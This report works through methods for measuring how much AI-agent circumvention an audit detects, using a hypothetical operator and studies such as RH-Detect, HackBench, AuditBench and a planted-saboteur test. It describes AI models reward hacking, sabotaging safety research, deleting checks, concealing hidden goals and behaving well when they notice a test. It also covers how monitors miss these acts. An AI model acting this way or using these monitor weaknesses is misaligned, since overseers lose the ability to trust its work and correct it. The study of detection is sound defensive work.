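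The table shows how often each target judged the test more realistic than a transcript of real use. The Dish experiment used only coding scenarios, so it has its own baseline.

| Target | Standard Petri | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding only | With Dish, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
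| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In coding scenarios, combining the methods worked better than using either alone. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 identified the test in more than nine out of ten comparisons even with critique refinement.

More realistic tests can produce different results because the scenarios have changed, not only because the target has stopped hiding misbehaviour. Under critique refinement, concerning behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this to the scenarios becoming longer, more gradual and less blatant. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come largely from drastic acts that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator after a blunt order to stand down, and the realistic tests no longer contained such orders. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the harm was obvious, but went along with them when they were buried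 in routine work.

The method also uses computing time that an auditor could spend on longer tests. When the researchers gave the auditor model 235 turns over several branches on about the same budget, the worst branches contained more concerning behaviour than the refined tests but were much less realistic. An auditor looking for any example of misbehaviour would do better with the extra turns, while one who suspects that the target behaves well only when it notices a test has more reason to use the refined tests.

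Evidence is mixed on whether more realistic tests change how often targets reward hack. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in cheating when the auditor model had real deployment materials, while Slater and colleagues found less cheating with the same materials under their own grading. Neither result suggests that artificial-looking tests had been suppressing much reward hacking.

A more direct approach is to keep the scenario the same, suppress the internal signals that accompany the target model's belief that it is in a test, and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more often, the increase is a rough estimate of how much misbehaviour its awareness of the test was preventing, though suppressing the signals may also disturb other behaviour. Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind in its system card for Mythos Preview. An outside auditor can run such a test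 only with access to the model's internals, which public access to a commercial model does not normally provide.

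## Measuring what share of circumvention an audit detects

Suppose Norvale's auditor searches 10,000 transcripts and confirms 20 incidents of circumvention. The detection rate is 80% if the transcripts contain 25 incidents but only 10% if they contain 200, and the auditor's list would be the same in both cases. In real use nobody knows the total, since a method that could count every incident would make the audit unnecessary.

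Researchers therefore test audits on material for which they already know the answer. They can collect transcripts that people or fixed rules have labelled as cheating or honest. They can also train a model to misbehave in a particular way and ask auditors to find out what it does, or set impossible tasks like those in ImpossibleBench and count every pass as an incident. Impossible tasks produce no honest passes, so the tester has to add solvable ones to measure false alarms. All three methods give a real detection rate, but only for misbehaviour that somebody planted, provoked or recognised.

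### Labelled transcripts

Quan and colleagues assembled RH-Detect from eleven public datasets and tested detectors on 5,021 examples from six of them. About half of these examples are reward hacks. The researchers kept each dataset's own labels, which differ in reliability. People reviewed the labels in MALT, METR's collection of agent runs on software and research tasks, and in TRACE, a set of coding-agent runs with simulated tools. A third dataset, Countdown-Code, uses a fixed rule that labels a run a hack if the agent's rewritten test file no longer contains the line that checks which numbers the solution used.

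Nearly three quarters of the examples come from the two largest datasets, which consist of short answers that a model wrote on request. The overall scores therefore mostly measure how well detectors recognise short, deliberately produced examples of cheating. Only one of the two datasets had its labels checked, and a language model did the checking.

The detectors were six inexpensive language models. Each read a transcript and estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that it contained reward hacking. A score of 50 or more counted as a flag. The instructions listed typical forms of reward hacking, such as tampering with tests and exploiting flaws in tools, so the experiment measured how well the models detected broadly expected kinds.

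Quan and colleagues summarise each detector's performance with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen clean transcript. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that scores every hack above every clean transcript gets 1.

| Detector | AUROC, all six datasets | AUROC, MALT and TRACE | Accuracy, other four datasets | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE |
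|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.878 | 96% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.902 | 96% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.847 | 92% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.791 | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.871 | 74% | 83% |

The sixth detector, Grok 4.1 Fast, reached 0.960 but never ran on MALT, because its provider withdrew it before the researchers had finished.

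MALT and TRACE are the datasets in which agents use tools over many steps, so they most resemble what an auditor of agents has to read. The four stronger detectors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on them than on the short answers. GPT-5 Nano was more accurate on them because it raised far fewer false alarms. The two groups of datasets also differ in length, labelling and types of cheating, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the change in accuracy. The gap might have been wider with the full data, because all 153 examples that the researchers excluded for length came from MALT and made up more than a quarter of it.

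### How a high AUROC can hide many misses

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would produce more false alarms than an auditor could handle. Suppose a detector scores six of ten hacks above every clean transcript, and the other four above three quarters of the clean transcripts but below the remaining quarter. Its AUROC is 0.9, which is high, but an auditor who can tolerate only a few false alarms will find just the six, because catching the other four means also flagging a quarter of all clean transcripts.

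Gemini's results on MALT and TRACE follow this pattern. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean transcripts and missed about a third of the hacks, despite an AUROC of 0.902. On the other four datasets it missed only about 6%. At the MALT and TRACE rates, if 50 of Norvale's 10,000 transcripts contained incidents, the detector would find 33 of them and raise about 120 false alarms. To find the other 17, the auditor would have to lower the threshold and read many more clean transcripts. A detection rate is therefore useful to an auditor only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

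The score also depends on which parts of a transcript the detector reads. On a fixed set of 800 examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.977 with the full transcript, 0.950 without the agent's reasoning and 0.645 with the reasoning alone. When Qwen picked out suspicious passages and judged only those, it scored 0.958. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano picked the passages for it, the score fell to 0.879. An auditor who saves money by using a small model to select passages for a larger one should therefore test the two together.

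### Finding one command in a million characters

RH-Detect's experiments left out the longest transcripts, whereas the HackBench benchmark consists mainly of long ones. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) built HackBench from 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research. Half of the records are over a million characters long, and the typical one contains 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. A monitor has to identify the commands involved in the hack rather than just flag the record.

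The researchers had hoped to use hacks that agents committed without prompting, but agents rarely cheated when their instructions prohibited it, and then only in a few ways. The researchers therefore had a model insert hacks of eight types into 128 honest records and adjust the later outputs to match. The other 41 records contain unprompted hacks.

| Monitor | Share of hacking commands found | Share of named commands that were hacks |
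|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 37% |

These are averages over the records for five of the eight models tested. Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the commands in the average record. Naming exact commands is a stricter test than flagging a transcript, so an auditor who only needs to know which runs to read might do better. Every record contains a hack, so the results don't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. GPT-5.6 Sol also made the initial selection of natural hacks, which people then checked, so the benchmark excludes any natural hacks it overlooked.

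### Detecting when hacking begins in training

An audit can also examine a model during training. If the audit detects reward hacking soon after it starts, the operator can stop the run and return to an earlier version of the model. Researchers rarely know when the hacking started, so it is hard to measure how quickly an audit detected it.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a weakness in the scoring used to train a model, so that they could date when the model began to exploit it. A judge model scored each answer against written criteria, and the model in training learned to produce answers that scored well. The researchers added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and also recorded the score without the bonus. They dated the start of hacking to the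 training step at which the two scores had clearly diverged and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. This date depends on the chosen thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in eight settings, and hacking emerged in six. They then gave a detection agent the prompts, answers, visible scores and criteria from each of those six runs, but no information about the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed and estimated when the change happened. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its timing was off by an average of 20 training steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was tested with four different models and also detected hacking in all six runs with each, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps.

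Two simpler monitors, which judged answers one at a time, missed three of the six runs. In one of the other three, a monitor raised its alarm 146 steps before the reference date, so that detection may have been a coincidental false alarm. An answer that praises itself may look harmless on its own, and the problem becomes visible only when such answers become more common. An auditor of finished agents could likewise compare transcripts over time, for example Norvale's from August with those from May.

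The experiment planted only one weakness per run. The comparison included no runs without hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Still, the detection agent worked without being told which feature earned the bonus, and few of the other tests described so far withhold as much information from the detector.

### Auditing games and AuditBench

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues held in 2025 with a model trained to pursue reward hacking and conceal that objective. Three of four human teams discovered the objective, but four attempts on one model are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Success may also depend on the auditors' access. In another game, auditors who could only send messages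 to the models and read the replies failed to identify the ones deliberately hiding their abilities.

People can't repeat an auditing game on the same model, because they already know what was planted in it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which also uncovered a planted goal. AuditBench extends this test to many models, so researchers can calculate a success rate.

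AuditBench contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter the user in nearly every reply, while others show their behaviour only in particular situations. One behaviour resembles the cheating in ImpossibleBench. Given an impossible coding problem, the model writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

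An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, a helper model writes many fragments of plain text, and the audited model continues them outside the usual chat format. The audited model may then reveal something it has learned to hide in conversation.

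More evidence did not always help the investigator, whose overall success rate fell to 30.9% when it could also read results from Petri. It identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. It tended to follow up Petri's suggestions and explore less on its own. With the models that fake solutions to impossible problems, one tool found internal signals related to competitive programming, but investigators then asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

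How the researchers trained the models affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training not to confess. Nobody knows which group a model that misbehaves naturally would resemble. The researchers also note that behaviours instilled by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

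AuditBench's scoring is generous. The investigator knows the model has a hidden behaviour and succeeds if one of ten guesses is correct. If an auditor gave Norvale ten suspicions and only one was correct, Norvale would still have to do much of the work of identifying it. Because every model has a planted behaviour, the success rate doesn't measure how often the investigator would find fault with a normal model.

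### The saboteur test

A smaller experiment did include normal models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic conducts before it releases a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without that training.

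Anthropic's internal version of Petri tested the models with about 700 seed instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one whose training had encouraged the most blatant damage. For the other two, its summary report didn't mention sabotage, and their average scores were no worse than those of the normal models. The auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the summary left those notes out, and averaging over many conversations hid the high scores. Bowman found most of the examples by reading the highest-scoring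 transcripts.

The same tests therefore detected either one or all three of the saboteurs, depending on whether a person read the worst transcripts. The two normal models also made the task unusually hard for the automated auditor, because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. All three saboteurs' scores would have stood out against those of the released Sonnet 4.5. An operator whose agents often misbehave in minor ways may have the same problem, since averages can then hide one agent with a serious fault.

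The saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage, and some stated their intentions explicitly in their reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit can catch a model that sabotages openly. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well during them might escape detection. The sample of five models is also small enough that coin tosses would classify them all correctly one time in 32.

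### Designs for unanticipated kinds

To measure how much unanticipated circumvention an audit detects, the tester has to control what the auditor has been told. The easiest way is to withhold one category of circumvention, such as altered time limits. The tester removes every mention of it from the auditor's instructions and examples, then plants some cases of it among the transcripts.

Norvale ran a rough version of this test in June. The monitor flagged only 7 of the 20 transcripts showing kinds of act that its instructions didn't describe, a much smaller share than for the kinds they did describe. Those 20 acts may have been subtler, so the missing descriptions may not explain the difference. To find out, Norvale could add the descriptions and run the monitor again on the same 20 transcripts. If it then flagged 15, the missing descriptions would account for 8 of the misses, and the other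 5 would be acts the monitor misses even with a description. Norvale should repeat this with each category in turn, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual category.

If the detector is a language model, withholding altered time limits from the auditor's instructions doesn't ensure that they are new to the model, because its training data may describe them. Tricks that nobody has written about would be harder to recognise, so the measured rate probably overstates how many of them the audit would detect.

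Quan and colleagues ran a related experiment, withholding a whole dataset instead of a category. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect hacks in five datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on the School of Reward Hacks dataset. Several datasets contain similar tricks, so most of the withheld material was of a kind the model had already seen in training.

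The detector's performance fell further when the test material differed more from the training material. When trained on free-form answers, it had an AUROC of 0.997 on other free-form answers but only 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, slightly worse than guessing. Only the multiple-choice set includes flattery of the user's opinions, but the change of format may explain much of the drop. Whatever the cause, the nearly perfect score on free-form answers didn't predict the failure on multiple-choice questions.

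A stronger design has a separate team choose and plant the misbehaviour, so that the people who write the auditor's instructions can't tailor them to it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. A human researcher played a misaligned AI system and carried out 10 AI safety experiments, both honestly and with self-chosen flaws meant to reverse the main conclusion. This produced 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones, which contained 33 separate flaws in total.

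Twenty-five people conducted 104 audits of single projects. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, the complete logs and code, and help from AI models, and they could run experiments. Their AUROC for telling sabotaged projects from honest ones was 0.59, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. At a threshold where they caught 51% of the sabotaged projects, they also accused 31% of the honest ones. They fully identified a flaw in 17% of the opportunities to do so and partly identified it in another 9%. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor made even a partial identification.

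In one project, four of five auditors fully identified a major flaw and the fifth identified it partly, but all five missed two other major flaws. An auditor who confirms one incident in a transcript should therefore keep reading for others.

Although they couldn't run experiments, AI auditors seemed to do somewhat better than people. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, with an AUROC of 0.73, and GPT-6 Astra fully identified 26%, with an AUROC of 0.74. The sample was too small to be sure that either model was better. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no person had noticed.

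The auditors had a general definition of sabotage with broad examples, such as code errors and selective reporting, but no description of the specific flaws, so many of the 33 flaws would probably count as unanticipated. However, the 17% figure comes from an expert who was trying to avoid detection and already knew the honest result. An agent that takes an unexpected shortcut to finish its task may not try to hide it, and auditors may then find it much more easily.

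The most realistic test of an audit uses naturally occurring incidents that come to light later. The auditor submits sealed findings, and a third party waits for other evidence about the same period, such as user complaints, damage or the results of a search with a better model. When that evidence reveals an incident, the third party checks whether the audit had found it.

Anthropic's searches for break-ins show the limits of such a score. The July scan found all three known incidents in the transcripts it read, but this is weak evidence of how much it detects, because Anthropic learned of those incidents from the scan itself. The wider search that followed was a fairer test, since Anthropic already knew of the four incidents it found, but it was looking for exactly that kind of incident. Such scores will also favour incidents that leave evidence elsewhere, because a trick that the scorer,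 the user and every later search all miss will never be added to the list of known incidents.

### Why rates on known kinds are probably too high

None of these studies gives a detection rate for unanticipated circumvention in real deployments, and no other published study appears to. Operators and auditors have rates only for planted or recognised cases, and there are several reasons to expect a lower rate for unanticipated ones.

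The people who write a detector's instructions usually know the same tricks as the people who build its test set. Slater and colleagues' experiments with Petri suggest how much even a one-paragraph description of known cheating can help an auditor model. A test set's labelled hacks also exclude any that its makers failed to notice. If the dataset contains such a hack, it is labelled clean, and a detector that correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. Li and colleagues cite two studies which found that existing benchmarks may overestimate how well monitors perform, because the benchmarks use fairly short transcripts and few kinds of hack.

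The mix of incidents also changes. Operators train their agents not to use known tricks, and if this works, a growing share of the remaining incidents will be of other kinds. Suppose an audit detects 85% of incidents of described kinds and 35% of the others. On a test set where 90% of incidents are of described kinds, it detects 80% overall. If training removes most of the described kinds of incident from real use, so that the two groups are equally common, the same audit detects 60%.

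Current audits may detect more than some of the published rates suggest. RH-Detect used cheap models as detectors, and AuditBench used a small model as its investigator and tightly limited how much it could write. An act that nobody anticipated can also be easy to notice, as when an agent generates strange network traffic. The size of the overestimate is therefore uncertain, and a particular audit may be an exception.

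Norvale's auditor can still report separate detection rates for the described kinds of circumvention and for other kinds, with the number of cases behind each rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The number of cases matters because tests of unanticipated kinds tend to be small. Norvale's 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 15% to 59%. With 35 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 26% and 45%.

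## Measuring what an audit adds, and estimating what everyone missed

Measuring what an audit adds to operator review requires comparing the audit's findings with the operator's for the same activity. The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents neither found.

### Comparing two lists of incidents

Norvale's coding agents completed 40,000 logged runs in September. On 1 October, the company hired an auditor to search those runs for circumvention. Norvale and the auditor could read the same transcripts, file changes and network logs. The runs had ended before Norvale hired the auditor, so the audit couldn't have led the company to tighten its live monitoring of them.

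On 15 October Norvale gives a third party a sealed list of the incidents its reviewers have confirmed, taken from its baseline record. The auditor submits its findings on 15 November without having seen the list. The third party then mixes the two sets, rewrites every case in the same format and passes them to adjudicators who don't know which side submitted each case. Without these steps, Norvale might judge the auditor's borderline cases more strictly than its own. If the adjudicators confirm a case that Norvale's reviewers had read and dismissed, it counts as the auditor's finding, because Norvale had concluded that nothing was wrong.

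After adjudication, the operator has 40 incidents and the audit 30, of which 18 are the same.

| | Audit found it | Audit missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator found it | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Operator missed it | 12 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 30 | Unknown | Unknown |

The audit added 12 incidents to those Norvale had found, bringing the known total to 52. It also missed 22 of the incidents Norvale had found, so it would have been a poor substitute for Norvale's own review.

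These numbers depend on what counts as one incident. Suppose that in 5 of the 18 shared cases, Norvale had reported an edited test and the auditor had reported a longer time limit in the same run. If each run counts as one incident, both sides found those 5. If each act counts separately, each side found one act and missed the other in those runs, so the overlap falls to 13, the audit adds 17, and the two sides together have found 57 incidents.

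Such partial matches may be common. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI auditors reviewed agent records that contained two rule violations. The auditors reported exactly one of the two in 62 to 100% of tasks, and both in at most a third. The researchers also found that their original answer key listed only one violation at a step that broke two rules, so it had penalised correct findings. Norvale's adjudicators should therefore look for every violation in a run, including any that neither side submitted.

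### Estimating how many incidents both sides missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Software engineers use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many faults in a program two inspectors both missed. In Norvale's case, the operator's 40 incidents are the marked animals and the audit is the later catch.

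The auditor found 18 of the 40, or 45%. If the auditor also found 45% of the incidents that Norvale missed, then the audit's 30 findings are 45% of the total, which makes the total 30 ÷ 0.45, or about 67. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. It can be biased when the numbers are small, and it fails when the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. A version by Chapman corrects for this. If the operator found *a* incidents, the audit found *b* and they share *m*, the estimated total is:

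(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (41 × 31 / 19) − 1 ≈ 66

The two sides know of 52, which leaves about 14 that neither found. The counts are small, so this estimate is imprecise, with a standard 95% interval of about 6 to 35. The estimate also depends on the unit of counting. If Norvale counted acts instead of runs, with an overlap of 13, the same formula would give a total of about 90.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, 1999) simulated two-person inspections with 48 combinations of inspector skill and fault difficulty. Chapman's estimator was the best of the six they compared for deciding whether to inspect a program again. They point out that an estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. Suppose Norvale's rule is to search again if the two sides have found less than 70% of incidents. Together they found 52 of an estimated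 66, or 79%, so Norvale wouldn't search again. That decision would still be right under the rule if the true total were 72, but not if it were 87, the top of the interval.

The interval covers only chance variation, not the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong, which can matter more. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, used public records to estimate how many separate test episodes lay behind the messages that OpenAI's agents wrote on a German-language wiki. His main method gave about 876 episodes, with a 95% interval of 784 to 1,008, but other reasonable ways of reconstructing the episodes gave roughly 800 to 1,400.

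### How shared blind spots break the estimate

Capture-recapture assumes that the auditor is as likely to find an incident that Norvale missed as one that Norvale found. This is usually optimistic, because some incidents are hard for anyone to spot. In one of El-Emam and Laitenberger's settings, a program has 20 easy faults and 10 hard ones. Each of two inspectors has a 72% chance of finding each easy fault and an 8% chance of finding each hard one. On average, they find 20 of the 30 faults together. Chapman's formula, applied to the average counts, gives a total of about 22, which implies that they missed 2 faults when they missed 10.

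Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also conclude that the method underestimates the faults remaining in software. They improved its estimates with a correction based on past experience. Norvale could look for a similar correction by planting a known number of incidents and checking how far the formula underestimates it, though the result would apply only to the kinds of incident it planted.

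The error is worst when neither side can detect a kind of incident at all. Suppose the September runs contain 30 more incidents in which an agent returned an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, which neither search can detect. The two lists still contain 40 and 30 incidents, with 18 on both, so the estimate is still 66. The real total is about 96, and the two sides have missed 44 incidents instead of 14. They have found 54% of the total and should search again, but Norvale would stop under its rule.

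The overlap can still give a lower limit on the number of incidents both searches missed. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that if two searchers tend to find the same items, the number both missed is at least the number only the first found times the number only the second found, divided by the number both found. For Norvale this is 22 × 12 / 18, or about 15, before allowing for chance. The overlap can't give an upper limit, because it would be the same however many incidents neither search could detect.

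An auditor and an operator are likely to miss the same problems if both search with language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. The panel gave only about as much information as two independent judges. Choosing an auditor that uses another company's model may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Mixing leading commercial models with openly available ones gave the most independent information. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve.

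These studies mostly asked models to judge answers, not to search long transcripts for circumvention, so the correlation between Norvale's monitor and its auditor could be weaker or stronger than the studies found. An auditor who compares files before and after each run, or has people read transcripts, will probably share fewer blind spots with the monitor than one who runs a similar model over the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model tends to accept a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, so an AI adjudicator similar to the agent might also accept the agent's bad excuse.

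Comparing two lists from the same company can also be falsely reassuring. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said its internal monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others. When one list contains everything on the other, the Lincoln–Petersen formula implies that the longer list is complete. But employees mostly notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which a monitor is also likely to catch, so the overlap provides little evidence about subtle circumvention.

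The formula can also overestimate the total if the two sides specialise. Suppose one group of runs has 40 incidents, of which Norvale finds 36, the auditor finds 10 and both find 9. Another group also has 40, of which Norvale finds 4, the auditor finds 20 and both find 2. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is exactly right for each group, but combining the lists gives about 109 instead of 80. Norvale should therefore calculate the estimate separately for activity that the two sides searched in very different ways.

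### What a clean random sample can rule out

Chang and Zhang show that, without assumptions about how the searchers' mistakes are related, the only way to pin down the number of missed items is to check a random sample of the items nobody flagged.

Suppose people read 3,000 random transcripts from the September runs that neither side flagged, and find no incidents. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts contained an incident, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper limit on *p*. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit.

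For Norvale's roughly 40,000 transcripts, the limit is about 40 missed incidents. The clean sample is consistent with the capture-recapture estimate of 14. A true number of 44 would be surprising, because a sample of 3,000 would miss all 44 only about 3% of the time. At a larger company with ten million unflagged transcripts, the same 0.1% limit would be 10,000 missed incidents.

This calculation assumes that the readers recognise every incident they read. If they recognise only 60%, the limit rises to 3 / (3,000 × 0.6), or about 0.17%, which allows almost 17,000 incidents in ten million transcripts. Norvale's chance of drawing a clean sample despite 44 missed incidents rises to 13%. If the readers can't recognise the object that equals everything, their clean sample provides no evidence about the 30 incidents that involve it.

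Norvale also needs evidence for the 60% rate. If AI models do the reading, it can't assume that a rate it measured on an earlier agent still applies, because *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rate can change with the transcripts it reads. The auditor should measure the rate on transcripts of the agent under audit, then recalculate the limit with a lower rate to see how much it changes. At 20%, for example, the larger company could have 50,000 incidents.

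Random samples must be large to measure rare events. In Chang and Zhang's worked example, human experts check papers that AI reviewers had rejected, and 192 checks are enough to estimate missed papers as a share of all submissions to within five percentage points. That margin would be too wide for Norvale, where perhaps one transcript in a thousand contains an incident. To rule out more than 100 incidents in ten million transcripts, people would have to read about 300,000 transcripts and find no incidents, or about 500,000 if they recognise only 60% of incidents.

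### Estimating the chance of a new kind of incident

Norvale may worry more about a trick it has never seen than about another edited test. The Good–Turing method gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind of incident. It divides the number of kinds of incident seen exactly once by the number of runs in a random sample. In August, Norvale found 6 incidents in a random sample of 2,000 evaluation runs. If 4 of them were each the only example of their kind, the chance is about 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%.

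If an auditor recalculates such a figure after every batch and stops once it is low enough, a limit that is valid for one fixed sample becomes unreliable, because each check is another chance to stop when the figure is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a limit that stays valid however often the auditor checks it.

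Their method resembles a gambler betting repeatedly that the chance of a run revealing a new kind of failure is below some threshold, say 1%. The gambler gains money on each run without a new kind and loses money on each run with one. If the chance is still above 1%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the money by 20. An auditor who stops when the money has grown 20-fold can therefore be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%. Early runs reveal many new kinds, which would ruin a gambler who bet everything from the start, so the method spreads the money over bets that start at different times.

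Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. With a correct label for every session, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A version that relied on an imperfect AI labeller and checked some of its labels needed 896 correct labels, but it had to run 8,943 sessions.

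Ordinary failures are much more varied and common than circumvention, so an auditor would need a threshold far below 10%. The method also gives a harmless new trick the same weight as a catastrophic one. It can count a new kind of trick only if someone recognises it as a failure, so it can't estimate the risk from tricks that every reviewer would overlook.

### Value that the counts leave out

The 12 incidents that the audit added are not equally important, so adjudicators should rate the severity of each before they learn who found it. Norvale also needs to know which of these incidents its regular review would have found anyway. The third party can withhold the less serious findings from the regular reviewers for a month and see which ones they find on their own. It has to report serious findings immediately, so nobody will know whether the reviewers would have found those.

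| What the agents did | New incidents | Severity | Found by regular review by 15 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a test file | 7 | Low | 4 |
| Lengthened a time limit | 3 | Moderate | 0 |
| Deleted a failing check and its log entry | 1 | Moderate | 0 |
| Put a colleague's password in a public file | 1 | Severe | Unknown, because Norvale removed it at once |

For 4 of the edited tests, the audit only found them up to a month sooner. A month's delay matters little for an edited test that nobody is using, but it could do serious harm when a password is public. Finding the password might justify the audit by itself, and readers couldn't see that from a total of 12.

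A corrected explanation of a known incident doesn't add to the count either. If the auditor's reruns show that unclear instructions didn't cause the longer time limits, Norvale can change the training that rewarded agents for passing tests, instead of rewriting the instructions and leaving the problem in place.

An operator can show that an audit changed a decision only if it wrote down its plans before seeing the findings. If Norvale had planned to let its agents edit live customer systems from 1 December and postponed this after the audit, the written plan would show the change. Norvale should also record why it postponed, because it might have done so without the audit.

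METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much detecting cheating can change a capability estimate used in decisions. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's cheating as failure, but counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. An evaluator who missed the cheating could have reported the higher figure. METR concluded that none of its figures was a robust measurement.

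### What each new finding costs

If Norvale paid $240,000 for the audit, each of the 30 incidents it found cost $8,000. But Norvale already knew about 18 of them, so each of the 12 new incidents cost $20,000. Leaving out the 4 new incidents that regular review soon found raises the figure to $30,000. These costs should include Norvale's own staff time, which isn't on the auditor's invoice.

The average can also hide how many more tokens the last few findings take. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares an AI auditor that checks agents' actions throughout a run with one that checks only when simple rules trigger it. On a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, the full auditor detected 81.5% of unsafe runs and used about 47,800 tokens per run. The selective auditor detected 37.0% at first. After tuning, it detected 72.8% and used 14,600 tokens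 per run. Each extra detection by the full auditor therefore took about 19 times as many tokens as the tuned auditor's average detection. The full auditor also wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs, twice the tuned auditor's rate.

### Findings that the audit prompted

Norvale hired the auditor on 1 October and had two weeks before it had to seal its list of incidents. In that time, its reviewers went back through old flags and found 9 of the 40 incidents on the list. Without an audit, Norvale might have known of only 31. With the audit, Norvale and the auditor together know of 52, which is 21 more. The auditor found 12 of those 21, and Norvale found the other 9 because the auditor was coming.

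An audit report should give both numbers. The 9 incidents are a real benefit, but they aren't evidence that the auditor searches well, since any firm deadline might have had the same effect. Counting them as ordinary operator review would be just as misleading, making that review look better than it normally is. If 5 of the 9 also appear in the auditor's findings, removing all 9 from Norvale's list changes the capture-recapture total from 66 to about 70, so the estimate doesn't depend much on them here.

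### Spending the money on operator review instead

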